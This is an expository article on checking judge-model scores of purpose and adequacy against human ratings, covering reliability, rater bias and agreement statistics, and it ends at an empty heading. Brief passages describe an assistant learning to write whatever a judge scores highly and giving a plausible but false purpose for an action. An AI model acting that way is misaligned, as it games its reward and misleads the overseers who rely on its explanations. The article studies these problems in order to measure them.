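# Automated scores of purpose and adequacy: checking them against human ratings and using them in monitoring and training

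## What an automated score estimates

Developers of AI systems often want to know whether an explanation makes the purpose of an action clear, or whether a summary gives its reader what they asked for. Only people can settle such questions, but asking them is slow and expensive, so developers have a program give the output a numerical score instead. The program is now often a judge model, a language model prompted or trained to produce the score. Developers use these scores to compare systems, monitor systems in operation and train new models.

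A teleology score estimates how well an explanation, action or output states or serves a purpose (the Greek *telos* means end or goal). An adequacy score estimates how well an output meets the need that prompted it. Neither is a standard measure, so two teams that report teleology scores may have measured different things.

In an invented example, an assistant that handles files and email explains each action in a sentence or two. A judge model scores each explanation from 0 to 100 for purpose, meaning how well it states what the action was for. The developers pick 300 explanations, and three people rate each one from 1 to 7 on the same question. The score has a correlation of 0.60 with the mean of the three ratings, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is no straight-line relation. These 300 explanations, which have both a score and human ratings, are the human-labelled sample.

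### Estimators and oracles

An oracle is a source whose answer is correct by definition. For example, the rules of chess are an oracle for checkmate because they define which positions count as checkmate. An estimator is a procedure that approximates a target quantity, with measurable bias and variance. The judge model in the invented example is an estimator, so its score would be wrong if it gave 85 to an explanation that left all three readers wondering what the action was for.

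The construct is the quality that the developers want to measure, which here is how well an explanation states a purpose. Nobody observes it directly, so the developers check the score against a criterion, which here is the mean of three human ratings. The score estimates the criterion, and the criterion is only evidence about the construct, so error can enter at both steps.

Bias is an estimator's average output minus its target. Variance is the mean squared distance of the outputs from their own average. One explanation in the invented sample has ratings of 3, 4 and 5. Their mean is the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, so the target is 50 on the 0-to-100 scale. If the judge model is equally likely to return 58, 59, 60, 61 or 62 each time it scores this explanation, its average is 60, its bias is +10 and its variance is 2. A second judge model that is equally likely to return 35, 40, 50, 60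 or 65 has no bias but a variance of 130.

The expected squared error of a single run is the squared bias plus the variance, which comes to 102 for the steady judge and 130 for the erratic one. If the developers average five independent runs, the variance falls to a fifth and the bias does not change. The expected squared error is then 100.4 for the steady judge and 26 for the erratic one, so the erratic judge is the better choice.

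Repeated runs show a score's variance but not its bias. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) gives a clinical example. A judge model twice scored experts' and an AI's plans for nineteen short rheumatology cases on two kinds of agreement with published guidance. The two runs agreed well, with intraclass correlations of 0.83 and 0.77 (1 means identical scores). But the judge rated the experts' plans above the AI's on one score and level with or below them on the other, and no independent panel of experts had yet checked either result.

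Social scientists treat random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to judge models. It argues that research on judge models has mostly studied reliability, and that the work on validity has relied on one kind of evidence, correlation with human judgements. The value of that evidence depends on the quality of the judgements. In SummEval, a much-used set of rated news summaries, the original annotators compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies checked judge models against those ratings but asked the models to score on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100, or to compare two summaries. One study gave the model no definition of fluency, and another used its own. A high correlation is hard to interpret in these cases because the people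 and the model were answering different questions.

The paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and some of the weaknesses it lists in judge models may be smaller in newer ones. Its point about human ratings still applies to newer models, because a better model cannot fix a badly defined criterion.

### Three things people call teleology

Researchers have measured at least three things under the name "purpose": whether an explanation cites a purpose, whether behaviour is directed at a goal, and whether an output serves its purpose.

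An explanation cites a purpose when it has the form "x happened in order to bring about y". An assistant that says "I moved the contract so that you would find it next to the invoice" is citing a purpose, whereas "I moved the contract because the folder was full" gives a mechanism. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, asked 54 people to explain what a car was doing in short animated driving scenes. Another 382 people rated 986 explanations, each of which received five to seven ratings. Among other things, they rated on a five-point scale how much an explanation targeted the car's goals, desires or intentions. This rating, called perceived teleology, predicted the perceived quality of an explanation better than any other feature in the study, though the same people supplied both ratings, which may have strengthened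 the link.

The teleology number in this study is a human rating. It could serve as a criterion for an automated score, but the study doesn't include one. The closest thing is a keyword filter that looked for phrases such as "in order to", "to let" and "have to", and flagged 138 of 361 plain descriptions of the scenes. Nobody had rated those descriptions, so the filter's accuracy is unknown, and "have to" would also catch a description of a car that had to stop because it ran out of fuel.

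Automated scores can be checked against people's judgements. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) does this in a related case, scoring statements that explain an agent's behaviour by what it believes. A score based on the causal relevance of the belief correlated 0.81 with people's average rankings, while one based on the belief's accuracy correlated only 0.36. Rankings from two halves of the human group correlated 0.94 with each other, so even the best score had room to improve.

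Goal-directed behaviour is a different object, since it needs no explanation at all. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed an early formal measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness. It asks how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For every level of success at the goal, take the most random behaviour that achieves that level. Call the resulting set of model behaviours $Q$. For a single decision $d$ among $n$ options in situation $s$, the measure for a system with behaviour $\pi$ is

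$$\max_{q \in Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log q(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

The paper's example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right. If the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, the model that best predicts its behaviour also gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the mouse's actual moves is −0.50. Predicting each direction with a probability of 0.5 gives an average of −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always moves away from it, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's position.

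The measure depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system that always responds to a situation in the same way gets the maximum score for being directed at its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that applying the measure to a language model and its output text would reveal little.

Low scores on a task may also reflect a lack of skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to take skill out. They tested language models on small subtasks, such as estimating the height of a block from noisy measurements, and simulated how well each model would do on a larger building task if it used those skills fully. Their measure is

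$$\frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of skills} - \text{random performance}}$$

A value of 1 means the model did as well as it could, even if it built a poor tower. Most of the models scored below 1, often because they stopped measuring too soon.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grid mazes and compared each move with the best possible one. When they put a useless key in the maze, the model picked it up in 17% of runs. They also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to recover the map the model seemed to be working from. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the recovered map, so much of the apparent wandering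 probably came from errors in the model's map.

None of these three measures was compared with human ratings of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues proved mathematical properties and tested policies of known quality in a small grid world, Everitt and colleagues compared their measure with two other behavioural measures, and Arghal and colleagues used the optimal route as a reference. A search algorithm can compute the shortest way through a maze, but there is no equivalent way to establish whether a walker deserves to be called goal-directed. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that such numbers measure only how well a formal model fits a system. Someone has to choose the model, and the choice matters because the same play may fit "win the match" and "win it by a wide margin" about equally well. Their conclusion seems right, and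 it leaves the measures useful for predicting behaviour once someone has named the goal.

*Agents and Devices* (2018), which compares how well a goal-seeking and a mechanical description each fit a system's behaviour, already mentioned that a comparison with human judgements was still worth doing. Researchers did make that comparison for the related task of inferring which goal a person is pursuing, and it led them to change their models. According to *Towards Computational Modeling of Human Goal Recognition*, a first model by Baker and colleagues disagreed with human subjects, but two revised versions, which allowed for subgoals and changes of goal, reproduced what people did.

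Whether an output serves its purpose depends on its effects. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) defines the behavioural value of an explanation as how often people decide correctly with it minus how often they do so without it. This measure leaves out people's opinions of the explanation, which may not predict how well they perform. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), users' satisfaction with an agent that explained itself had almost no correlation with the errors they later made (−0.07), although their satisfaction with the practice session had some (−0.39).

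The score in the invented example estimates only the first of these qualities, whether the explanation cites a purpose. A fluent but false explanation could score 95, so a high score does not show that the assistant acted for the purpose it cites. It also does not show that the explanation helped anyone.

### Adequacy, from preserved meaning to met need

The word "adequacy" has a longer record in evaluation, mainly in machine translation. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes a series of comparisons of translation systems that ARPA, the American defence research agency, ran in the early 1990s. The organisers first meant to measure how productive the systems made their users, but gave that up because it brought in too many variables (Hutchins, 1997). They instead measured other things, including adequacy, which is how well a fragment of text conveys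 the information in the source. They scored fluency, or whether the result reads like good English, separately.

Even this narrower quality, adequacy, has been judged by more than one criterion. According to *Meta-Evaluation of Translation Evaluation Methods* (2016), the Linguistic Data Consortium used a five-point scale for how much of the meaning of a human reference translation also appears in the machine translation. This scale compares the machine translation with a person's translation instead of the source text. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) objects that a reference shows only one acceptable way to express the source, so a translation can differ from it without any adequacy error.

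Adequacy in the wider sense, meaning adequacy to a need, is close to what ARPA had dropped. Miller (2001) traces it to a 1993 proposal to judge translation systems by how well their output serves the human work that follows. A translated recall notice may preserve every sentence and still be inadequate for a shop assistant who needs to find the batch number in ten seconds. Here an adequacy score measures how well a text meets the need, and people who know what the need was have to supply the criterion.

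### How a judge model produces a number

A developer who wants a score from 0 to 100 writes a prompt that contains the output, a description of the quality and an instruction to answer with a number. A language model does not pick its answer outright. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and numbers are tokens too. The simplest method takes the likeliest number and throws the other probabilities away. The alternative is an average of all the possible scores, each weighted by its probability:

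$$\text{score} = \sum_{k} p(s_k)\, s_k$$

Suppose that, in the invented example, the judge model assigns probabilities of 0.5 to a score of 70, 0.3 to 80 and 0.2 to 40 for one explanation. The most likely score is 70, and the weighted average is 67. For another explanation, it assigns 0.5 to 70, 0.4 to 80 and 0.1 to 75. The most likely score is still 70, but the weighted average is 74.5. *TrustJudge* (2025) criticises the simple method of taking the most likely score because it loses this information.

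Safety researchers regularly use the weighted average. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) follows earlier studies in having GPT-4o score answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, taking a weighted average over the number tokens. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on alignment and above 50 on coherence. Because these cut-offs are hard, a few points of bias in the scores can change the reported misalignment rate.

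Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the average score with the most likely score by how often the judge preferred the same response as human annotators. The average did better in 92 of 120 cases, largely because the most likely score produced so many ties. They also found that letting the judge reason in writing before it scores can hurt, since the model commits to one line of thought and the probabilities concentrate on a single number. When the small model Llama-3.1-8B scored one response at a time on one benchmark, removing the reasoning raised accuracy with the average from 72.7% to 79.3%. The models in that test are now old, but Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, still find that weighted scoring usually does better. They also find that the best score range varies with the judge and the dataset, so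 0 to 100 is not always the best choice.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that a commercial interface may reveal probabilities for only the 20 likeliest tokens, too few to cover the 101 possible answers on a scale from 0 to 100. One solution is to ask a yes-or-no question and use the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Another, from *One Prompt To Rule Them All* (2024), is to run the judge about 100 times and average the scores, which also works for judges that reason before scoring.

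All of this makes better use of what the model has computed. The spread of its probabilities measures the model's uncertainty between scores, but not how far the average lies from the ratings three readers would give. A judge model can assign a probability of 0.99 to the wrong score.

### Validity belongs to a use

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies measurement theorist Michael Kane's account of validity to machine learning. In this account, validity is a feature of how a score is interpreted or used, never of the instrument alone. Developers first state what they want to infer from the score and what would have to be true for the inference to hold, then collect evidence on those conditions.

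*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sorts the evidence by the question it answers: whether the score covers the whole construct or only the part that is easy to automate, whether it correlates with an outside criterion, and whether it correlates with measures of related qualities but not with measures of unrelated ones. The correlation of 0.60 in the invented example answers the second question, for 300 explanations and one way of asking people.

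How accurate an automated score must be depends on its use. If the developers compare the average scores of two versions of the assistant over thousands of explanations, random errors largely cancel, and so does a bias of +10 if it affects both versions equally. The comparison is misleading if the new version's explanations are longer but no better and the judge model scores longer explanations higher. Flagging a single bad explanation requires more accurate scores, because neither kind of error cancels.

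Chehbouni and colleagues give a real example of a similar contrast. Judge models can broaden an evaluation by widening the search for prompts that make a system misbehave, but if developers use them in the process meant to make the system safe, the resulting safe behaviour may be only superficial. The researchers therefore want developers to assess a judge model for a particular task, field and goal.

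Rewarding the invented assistant for high scores changes the explanations it writes. It will learn to write whatever the judge model scores highly, whether or not a reader would find a purpose in it. The 300 ratings are of explanations written before this training, so a correlation of 0.60 in that sample could support using the score to compare two versions without supporting its use in training.

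## Choosing the human assessment and collecting ratings

The correlation of 0.60 in the invented example is between a judge model's scores and the ratings of three people. If the raters misread the question, rushed, or knew which version of the assistant wrote each explanation, a judge model could match their ratings closely and still be a poor measure of purpose. The developers therefore have to decide what to ask and whom to ask before they calculate agreement.

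### Writing the question and the scale

The developers first phrase the quality as a question that a person can answer about a single item. In the invented example, raters judge how well the explanation states what the action was for, not whether the stated purpose was the real one. To learn that too, the developers need to show the raters a record of what the assistant did and ask a second question about accuracy.

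Next they describe the points on the scale, because otherwise one person's 5 may be another's 3. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) asked people to rate the logic of AI-written advice from 1 to 5 and described every point. A 1 meant that the recommendation had no support, contradicted the scenario or ignored its main constraint. A 3 meant that the reasoning mostly supported the recommendation but was incomplete or generic. A 5 meant that the recommendation followed very well and handled the trade-offs carefully. The instructions told raters not to reward advice for being kind or conventional, and to ask themselves whether they would give the same score to reasoning for a different stance. The judge model used the same rubric, which avoids the mismatch in the SummEval studies.

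In the invented example, a 1 could mean that the explanation gives no purpose, and a 4 could mean that the purpose is so general that it would fit many other actions, such as "to keep you organised". A 7 could mean that the explanation names a specific purpose and makes clear how the action serves it. Such descriptions are worth trying on a few people first. Gyevnar and colleagues used pilots to settle the wording and the number of items per person before both of their studies of driving explanations.

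### Choosing raters and items

Whether to use experts or lay people depends on whose judgement the quality concerns. The invented assistant explains itself to ordinary users, so they can rate it, but only doctors can say whether a summary of a clinical guideline gives a doctor what she needs. Both groups need preparation. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026), a study of AI scores for classroom teaching, used ratings from 63 specialists in mathematics teaching and 19 observers of general classroom quality, who had to earn a certificate and then recalibrate regularly. Gyevnar and colleagues walked lay people through a practice scene, tested them on the main concepts and dropped 26 who failed attention checks.

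The items should cover the whole range of quality. A random sample of a good assistant's explanations may contain too few bad ones to test whether the judge model can recognise them. The developers could instead draw equal numbers from each fifth of the score range. They should also record what share of the assistant's everyday output falls in each fifth, because the sample no longer has the same average as that output.

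Raters should not know where an item came from. According to *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), users' evaluations of language models reflect what users expect more than how the models perform. The developers should therefore hide the model's name and version, whether a person or a machine wrote the text, and the automated score. They should also shuffle the items, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh did. Blinding is never perfect, since a rater may learn to recognise a new version by its longer sentences.

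### Reliability and the number of raters

One rating per item is rarely enough. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the items, as opposed to accidents of who rated them and when. Suppose that each rating is the sum of a part common to all raters, with variance $\sigma_T^2$ across items, and a personal error with variance $\sigma_E^2$. If the errors are independent, averaging $k$ raters divides the error variance by $k$ and leaves the common part as it was. The reliability of the average is then

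$$\rho_k = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2/k} = \frac{k\,\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

where $\rho_1$ is the reliability of a single rater. The version on the right is the Spearman-Brown formula. In the invented example, the mean of three ratings has a reliability of 0.70. Solving the formula for a single rater gives

$$\rho_1 = \frac{\rho_3}{3 - 2\rho_3} = \frac{0.70}{3 - 1.40} \approx 0.44$$

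So more than half of the variation in one person's ratings is personal error. The formula also gives the reliability that the developers could expect from other numbers of raters:

| Raters per explanation | Reliability of their mean | Ratings needed for 300 explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 300 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 600 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 900 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 1,500 |
| 8 | 0.86 | 2,400 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 3,600 |

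Going from one rater to three raises reliability by 0.26 for 600 extra ratings, while going from eight to twelve raises it by 0.04 for 1,200. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) similarly reports that gains in simulated image labelling shrank beyond about six to eight raters. Six to eight raters will not suit every task. If a single rater had a reliability of only 0.20, the mean of eight would reach just 0.67, close to the 0.65 that Hardy and Kim take as the mark of success for human ratings of lessons.

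Reliability also depends on how much the items vary in quality. If the variance of the common part had been half as large across the 300 invented explanations, the same three raters, making errors of the same size, would have had a reliability of 0.54. This is another reason to sample across the whole range of quality.

Low reliability lowers the correlation between a score and the ratings, and developers can correct for that. The formula cannot detect a bias that all the raters share, because it counts everything they have in common as signal. If all three raters prefer long explanations, that preference adds to $\sigma_T^2$ and raises the reliability. Adding raters makes the average rating more repeatable but does not make it more valid, because the shared bias remains.

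The developers should keep every rating, with a code for the person who gave it. An explanation rated 4, 4 and 4 has the same mean as one rated 1, 4 and 7, but readers disagree about the second. With the codes, the developers can tell whether a low rating came from a poor explanation or from someone who rates everything low. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that an evaluation needs more raters once the analysis accounts for how each person rates across items. For one set of toxicity ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20. Using a different group of raters for each batch also added variation, so it is better to spread each person's work over all the batches.

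### How people rated explanations of a car's behaviour

The driving experiment by Gyevnar and colleagues comes closest to a worked example of ratings of purpose. In the first study, 54 writers each watched seven of 14 animations, which they could replay. They knew where a blue car was heading and wrote down what it did, why it took those actions to reach its goal, what influenced it, and what changes to the scene would have made it act differently. Half the writers read that the car drove itself. In the second study, 382 raters each watched one of the scenes and rated 13 explanations of it, which did not include plain descriptions.

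Besides perceived teleology, the raters judged on five-point scales how much each explanation targeted the actions of other road users and how much it targeted the road layout or traffic laws. They also counted the causes it mentioned and rated, again on five-point scales, how much they agreed that it was satisfying, complete and detailed enough. These last three ratings correlated above 0.8 with one another, so the researchers averaged them into a single measure of perceived quality.

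Perceived teleology was the best predictor of perceived quality. To establish this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted quality from all the features, then removed one feature at a time and compared the fits by AIC, where lower is better. The AIC was 14,262 without perceived teleology, 14,139 without road layout and laws, and 14,108 without other road users. Whether the writer had been thinking of a self-driving car or an ordinary one made no difference.

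The lead is less impressive when each feature is considered alone. Perceived teleology correlated with satisfaction at 0.31, and road layout and laws at 0.32. Explanations answering the "why" question did no better than those about what influenced the car. Both did slightly better than explanations of how things could have gone differently, by about the same margin. One reason may be that people mix kinds of explanation. Of the rated explanations, 73% contained at least two of the kinds that the researchers had asked for. Rating each kind on a separate scale was therefore better than making raters put every explanation into one category.

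The explanations written in answer to the "why" question got higher ratings for teleology, which suggests that the raters understood that scale. But nobody told the raters where the car was heading, so a high rating shows only that an explanation cited a goal, not that the goal was correct. Longer explanations also got higher quality ratings. A judge model could therefore match the human ratings to some extent just by rewarding length, so developers need separate tests for such shortcuts.

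### The human readiness to accept purposes

People may rate purpose explanations highly because purposes are informative, or because they accept purposes too easily. Psychologists study the second possibility with false statements such as "trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Davenport and Coley (2025), in *Means to an end*, gave nine false statements of purpose to 157 students. Those who had to answer within two seconds accepted 5.86 of them on average, and those who had to wait ten seconds before answering still accepted 4.52, about half.

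*Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, by Liquin and Lombrozo, cites earlier work in which even professional physical scientists made the same kind of mistake under time pressure. Liquin and Lombrozo also point out that people are selective, since adults quickly reject the idea that animals grow ears because they need to smell things. They propose that people judge a supposed purpose by how well the thing's form fits it. Fit is useful evidence, since wings are shaped as they are because of flying, but it can mislead, since noses also fit the purpose of holding up glasses. In their experiments, people were more likely to accept an unwarranted purpose when the fit was good, whether or not they had to hurry.

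Because of the same habit, raters may accept the invented assistant's explanation that it put a contract next to an invoice to help the user find the contract. That purpose fits the action very well, even if the assistant actually moved the file because the old folder was full.

The preference does not appear in every task. In a logic exercise described in *Persuasive Features of Scientific Explanations*, participants tended to reject explanations that cited intentions and accept mechanistic ones, perhaps because the exercise contained few hints that anything alive or moving was involved.

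People's goals also affect how they rate explanations. In *Goals Affect the Perceived Quality of Explanations*, Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo asked 412 people to rate explanations of made-up organisms and objects from 1 to 9. Some expected to make predictions afterwards from a thing's causes, and others from its function. The first group rated mechanistic explanations higher than purpose explanations (averages of 7.44 and 6.57), while the second group did the reverse (6.64 and 7.49). A second experiment, in which 496 people played the part of a museum assistant, found a similar reversal. A paid rater with no task to complete may therefore prefer different explanations from a user looking for a lost file, and developers can narrow this gap by giving raters the user's task.

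A score that tracks such ratings reproduces their bias. Suppose that, in the invented example, raters add half a point whenever an explanation cites a plausible purpose, whether or not it is true. Other things being equal, a judge model that does the same will correlate better with the ratings than one that checks the purpose against the record of what the assistant did. Developers who choose between the two by correlation will therefore choose the biased one. Collecting more ratings from the same kind of people will make them more confident in that choice without removing the bias.

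A good reply to this is that developers sometimes want to measure the raters' impression. If a company wants explanations that satisfy its users, a liking for purposes is part of what it wants to measure. Some philosophers go further and say that what makes an explanation good depends on the context and the interests of the person asking. On that view, the raters in the study by Vasilyeva and colleagues were right to change their preferences. The reply works as long as the raters want the same things as the users. It does not help someone who relies on the explanation being true, such as an administrator trying to find out why the assistant deleted a folder.

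For uses like that, developers can at least avoid rushing their raters. A short briefing may also help. Davenport and Coley had some students read a text on when purpose explanations are appropriate and then write a few of their own. These students accepted fewer false purposes than students who read an unrelated text (an average of 4.66 of the nine statements, against 5.55), although Davenport and Coley had expected them to accept more. The statements were not about the behaviour of software, so developers would need to try the briefing on their own raters.

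### When ratings and outcomes part

Even careful expert ratings can be a poor guide to the result people care about. Hardy and Kim had 16 language models read transcripts of American fourth- and fifth-grade mathematics lessons and score aspects of the teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with students' mistakes. They compared the scores with trained observers' ratings and with value-added measures, which estimate how much more a teacher's students learned in a year than their earlier results and circumstances would predict.

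Models that agreed more closely with the experts did not agree more closely with the learning gains, and often agreed less. Combining models did not help. Giving more weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge often made the match with learning gains worse, and so did keeping only the lessons on which all the models in a group agreed.

Part of the reason is that the experts' own ratings were only weakly related to learning. In a check on four aspects of teaching, Kendall's tau between expert ratings and learning gains ranged from 0.02 to 0.12. Tau is the share of pairs of lessons that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, even a tau of 0.12 means that expert ratings and learning gains agreed on the order of only 56% of pairs. A model, even a more capable one, can therefore agree more with the experts without getting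 any better at predicting learning gains.

The comparison puts both the experts and the models at a disadvantage, because learning gains are noisy and reflect a whole year of teaching, while each rating covers part of one lesson. The experts also watched video, whereas the models had only a transcript. The study is therefore weak evidence about how well experts can recognise good teaching, but it still gives a strong reason to collect outcome data when the outcome is what matters. The developers of the invented assistant could count how often users undo an action after reading the explanation, or test whether users can predict what the assistant will do next. For the recall notice, they could time how long a shop assistant takes to find the batch number.

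### Disagreement that is not error

The Spearman-Brown formula treats every difference between raters as error, but some differences are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) gives the example of raters who disagree about how helpful an answer is because some want a longer one. More than one rating may then be correct, and a single "gold" label hides this. In the invented example, "to match the March folder" may be clear to someone who knows the office's filing system and meaningless to a new colleague. The developers could report the two groups' ratings separately, since an average would not describe either group.

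When people disagree a lot, a judge model can agree with them more than they agree with each other. Poole and Jahanbakhsh collected 549 ratings from 52 people on the logic of 299 pieces of advice. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements most. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.101 between two readers and 0.212 between a reader and the judge model, GPT-4o.

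A judge model that comes near the average opinion will agree with individual readers better than they agree with each other, because its comparison with a reader includes only that reader's personal errors and any errors of its own, instead of the personal errors of two readers. The result therefore doesn't show that the judge was twice as good as a person. Both agreement values are also low in absolute terms. The advice varied little in quality, with average human ratings between 3.88 and 4.10 for the three kinds of response, which leaves less room for agreement.

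The judge put the three kinds of response in the same order as the human readers did, but it overstated how much adapting the model lowered the ratings, a problem that kappa does not show. On average, the readers rated advice from the unmodified model at 4.10 and advice from the most heavily adapted one at 3.88, a drop of 0.22. The judge gave averages of 3.97 and 3.41, a drop of 0.56, which is two and a half times as large.

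*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) sought a fairer way to compare judge models with people. One of its datasets consists of commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. Six people rated from 0 to 4 how well each message explained the reason for the change, which is close to a teleology score. All six gave the same rating to only 21% of the messages. Earlier studies had compared judges with the whole panel's pooled rating but had compared people with one another. This favours the judges, because pooling removes much of the noise. The 2026 study instead compared each rater with the median of the others. On this basis, the best judges from three earlier studies fell below the human level overall, and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did not do consistently better.

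Much of the judges' apparent advantage over people on some of the most disputed items comes from how the items were chosen. If researchers pick items because certain raters disagreed on them, those raters are bound to look less consistent than a judge that had no part in the selection. A human rater put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage in rating the adequacy of code summaries.

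The developers in the invented example kept the individual ratings, which the held-out comparison requires, but three raters are too few for it. Holding one out leaves a panel of two, and the minimum given by He and colleagues is four raters in total. A fourth rating for each of the 300 explanations would meet that minimum and, by the Spearman-Brown formula, raise the reliability of the mean from 0.70 to 0.76.

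## Measuring how closely the score follows the ratings

Once the developers in the invented example have their 900 ratings, they can compare each explanation's score with the average of its three ratings. Most studies summarize this comparison with a correlation, but a judge model's scores can correlate perfectly with the ratings and still be wrong for every explanation.

### Six statistics

Let $S_i$ be the score of explanation $i$, and let $H_i$ be its average human rating, converted to the same scale from 0 to 100. Pearson's correlation, the kind in the invented example, measures how closely the points follow a straight line:

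$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)(H_i - \bar H)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2 \, \sum_i (H_i - \bar H)^2}}$$

Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks instead of values. It is 1 whenever the score puts the explanations in the same order as the raters do, even if the gaps between scores don't match the gaps between ratings. Kendall's tau, which Hardy and Kim used for lessons, also depends only on order.

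Adding 30 points to every score changes none of these correlations. To find out whether the scores are too high or too low, developers need the errors themselves. The mean absolute error is the average distance between score and rating, and the signed bias is the average difference with its direction kept:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |S_i - H_i| \qquad \text{Bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (S_i - H_i)$$

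Weighted kappa depends on both the order and the size of the errors. Its usual quadratic form divides the average squared disagreement by the average that would result from pairing scores and ratings at random:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (S_i - H_i)^2}{\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_i\sum_j (S_i - H_j)^2}$$

Three more invented judge models show how much these statistics can diverge. Each model scores five explanations whose average human ratings are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60.

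| Invented judge | Scores | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Weighted kappa | MAE | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 30 | +30 |
| B | 30, 20, 50, 40, 60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 8 | 0 |
| C | 5, 10, 15, 20, 100 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 26 | −10 |

Judge A scores every explanation 30 points too high. It would do well at picking the best of several explanations, but a monitor that flags scores below 50 would flag none of these five, although people rated three of them below 50. Judges B and C have the same Pearson correlation, but B makes small errors that swap the order of neighbouring explanations, while C gets the order exactly right and the values badly wrong. Developers who want to rank outputs should therefore look at Spearman or Kendall, and those who want to use a cut-off should look at the errors near it.

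### One judge on two scales

Measured agreement depends on the rating scale as well as the statistic. *RECITE* (Ro and Abbasi-Asl, 2026) tested how well language models revise the eligibility rules for clinical trials. GPT-4o compared each revision with the one the trial had adopted, scored the match from 0 to 4, and separately judged whether the revision was acceptable. Ten experts then rated 160 revisions, which gave 200 pairs of human and automated ratings. On the five-point scale, weighted kappa between GPT-4o and the experts was 0.694, within the range of 0.531 to 0.823 among the experts. For the acceptability judgment, ordinary kappa was only 0.292, and it varied about three times as much as the weighted kappa.

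A pass-or-fail answer gives no credit for near agreement. In another invented case, people rate eight revisions 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the judge rates them 0, 1, 3, 3, 2, 2, 4 and 4. The judge is never more than one point off, and weighted kappa is 0.86. But if the pass mark is 3, each of the four revisions they rate differently passes on one rating and fails on the other. The judge and the people then agree on only four of the eight revisions, which is no more than chance would produce, so kappa is 0.

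The choice of scale also changed which model looked best. On the five-point scale, GPT-4o rated its own revisions 3.0 on average and Llama-3.1-70B's 2.8, but it judged 38% of Llama's revisions acceptable and only 20% of its own. Ro and Abbasi-Asl use the five-point score as their main measure because it agrees better with the experts. That is reasonable for comparing models, but anyone deciding whether to accept a single revision needs the pass-or-fail judgement, which agrees only weakly with the experts.

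### The uncertainty in a correlation of 0.60

Another 300 explanations would give the developers in the invented example a somewhat different correlation. To estimate how different, they can transform $r$ into a quantity whose sampling error depends almost entirely on the number of items:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N-3}}$$

A correlation of 0.60 gives a $z$ of 0.693, with a standard error of 0.058. The 95% interval for $z$ runs from 0.579 to 0.807, which converts back to correlations from 0.52 to 0.67. With only 50 explanations, the interval for the correlation would run from 0.39 to 0.75.

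The formula assumes that the explanations are independent and that scores and ratings have a roughly bell-shaped joint distribution. A bootstrap avoids the second assumption. It draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculates the correlation each time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) did this 5,000 times for two small judge models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100. For Qwen's correlation of 0.340 with human ratings, the bootstrap interval was 0.18 to 0.49, while the formula gives 0.24 to 0.44. Even the bootstrap interval may be too narrow, because the 300 answers responded to only 100 questions and the bootstrap treated them as independent. If several of the invented assistant's explanations come from one user's session, the developers should resample whole sessions.

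### The ceiling set by the raters

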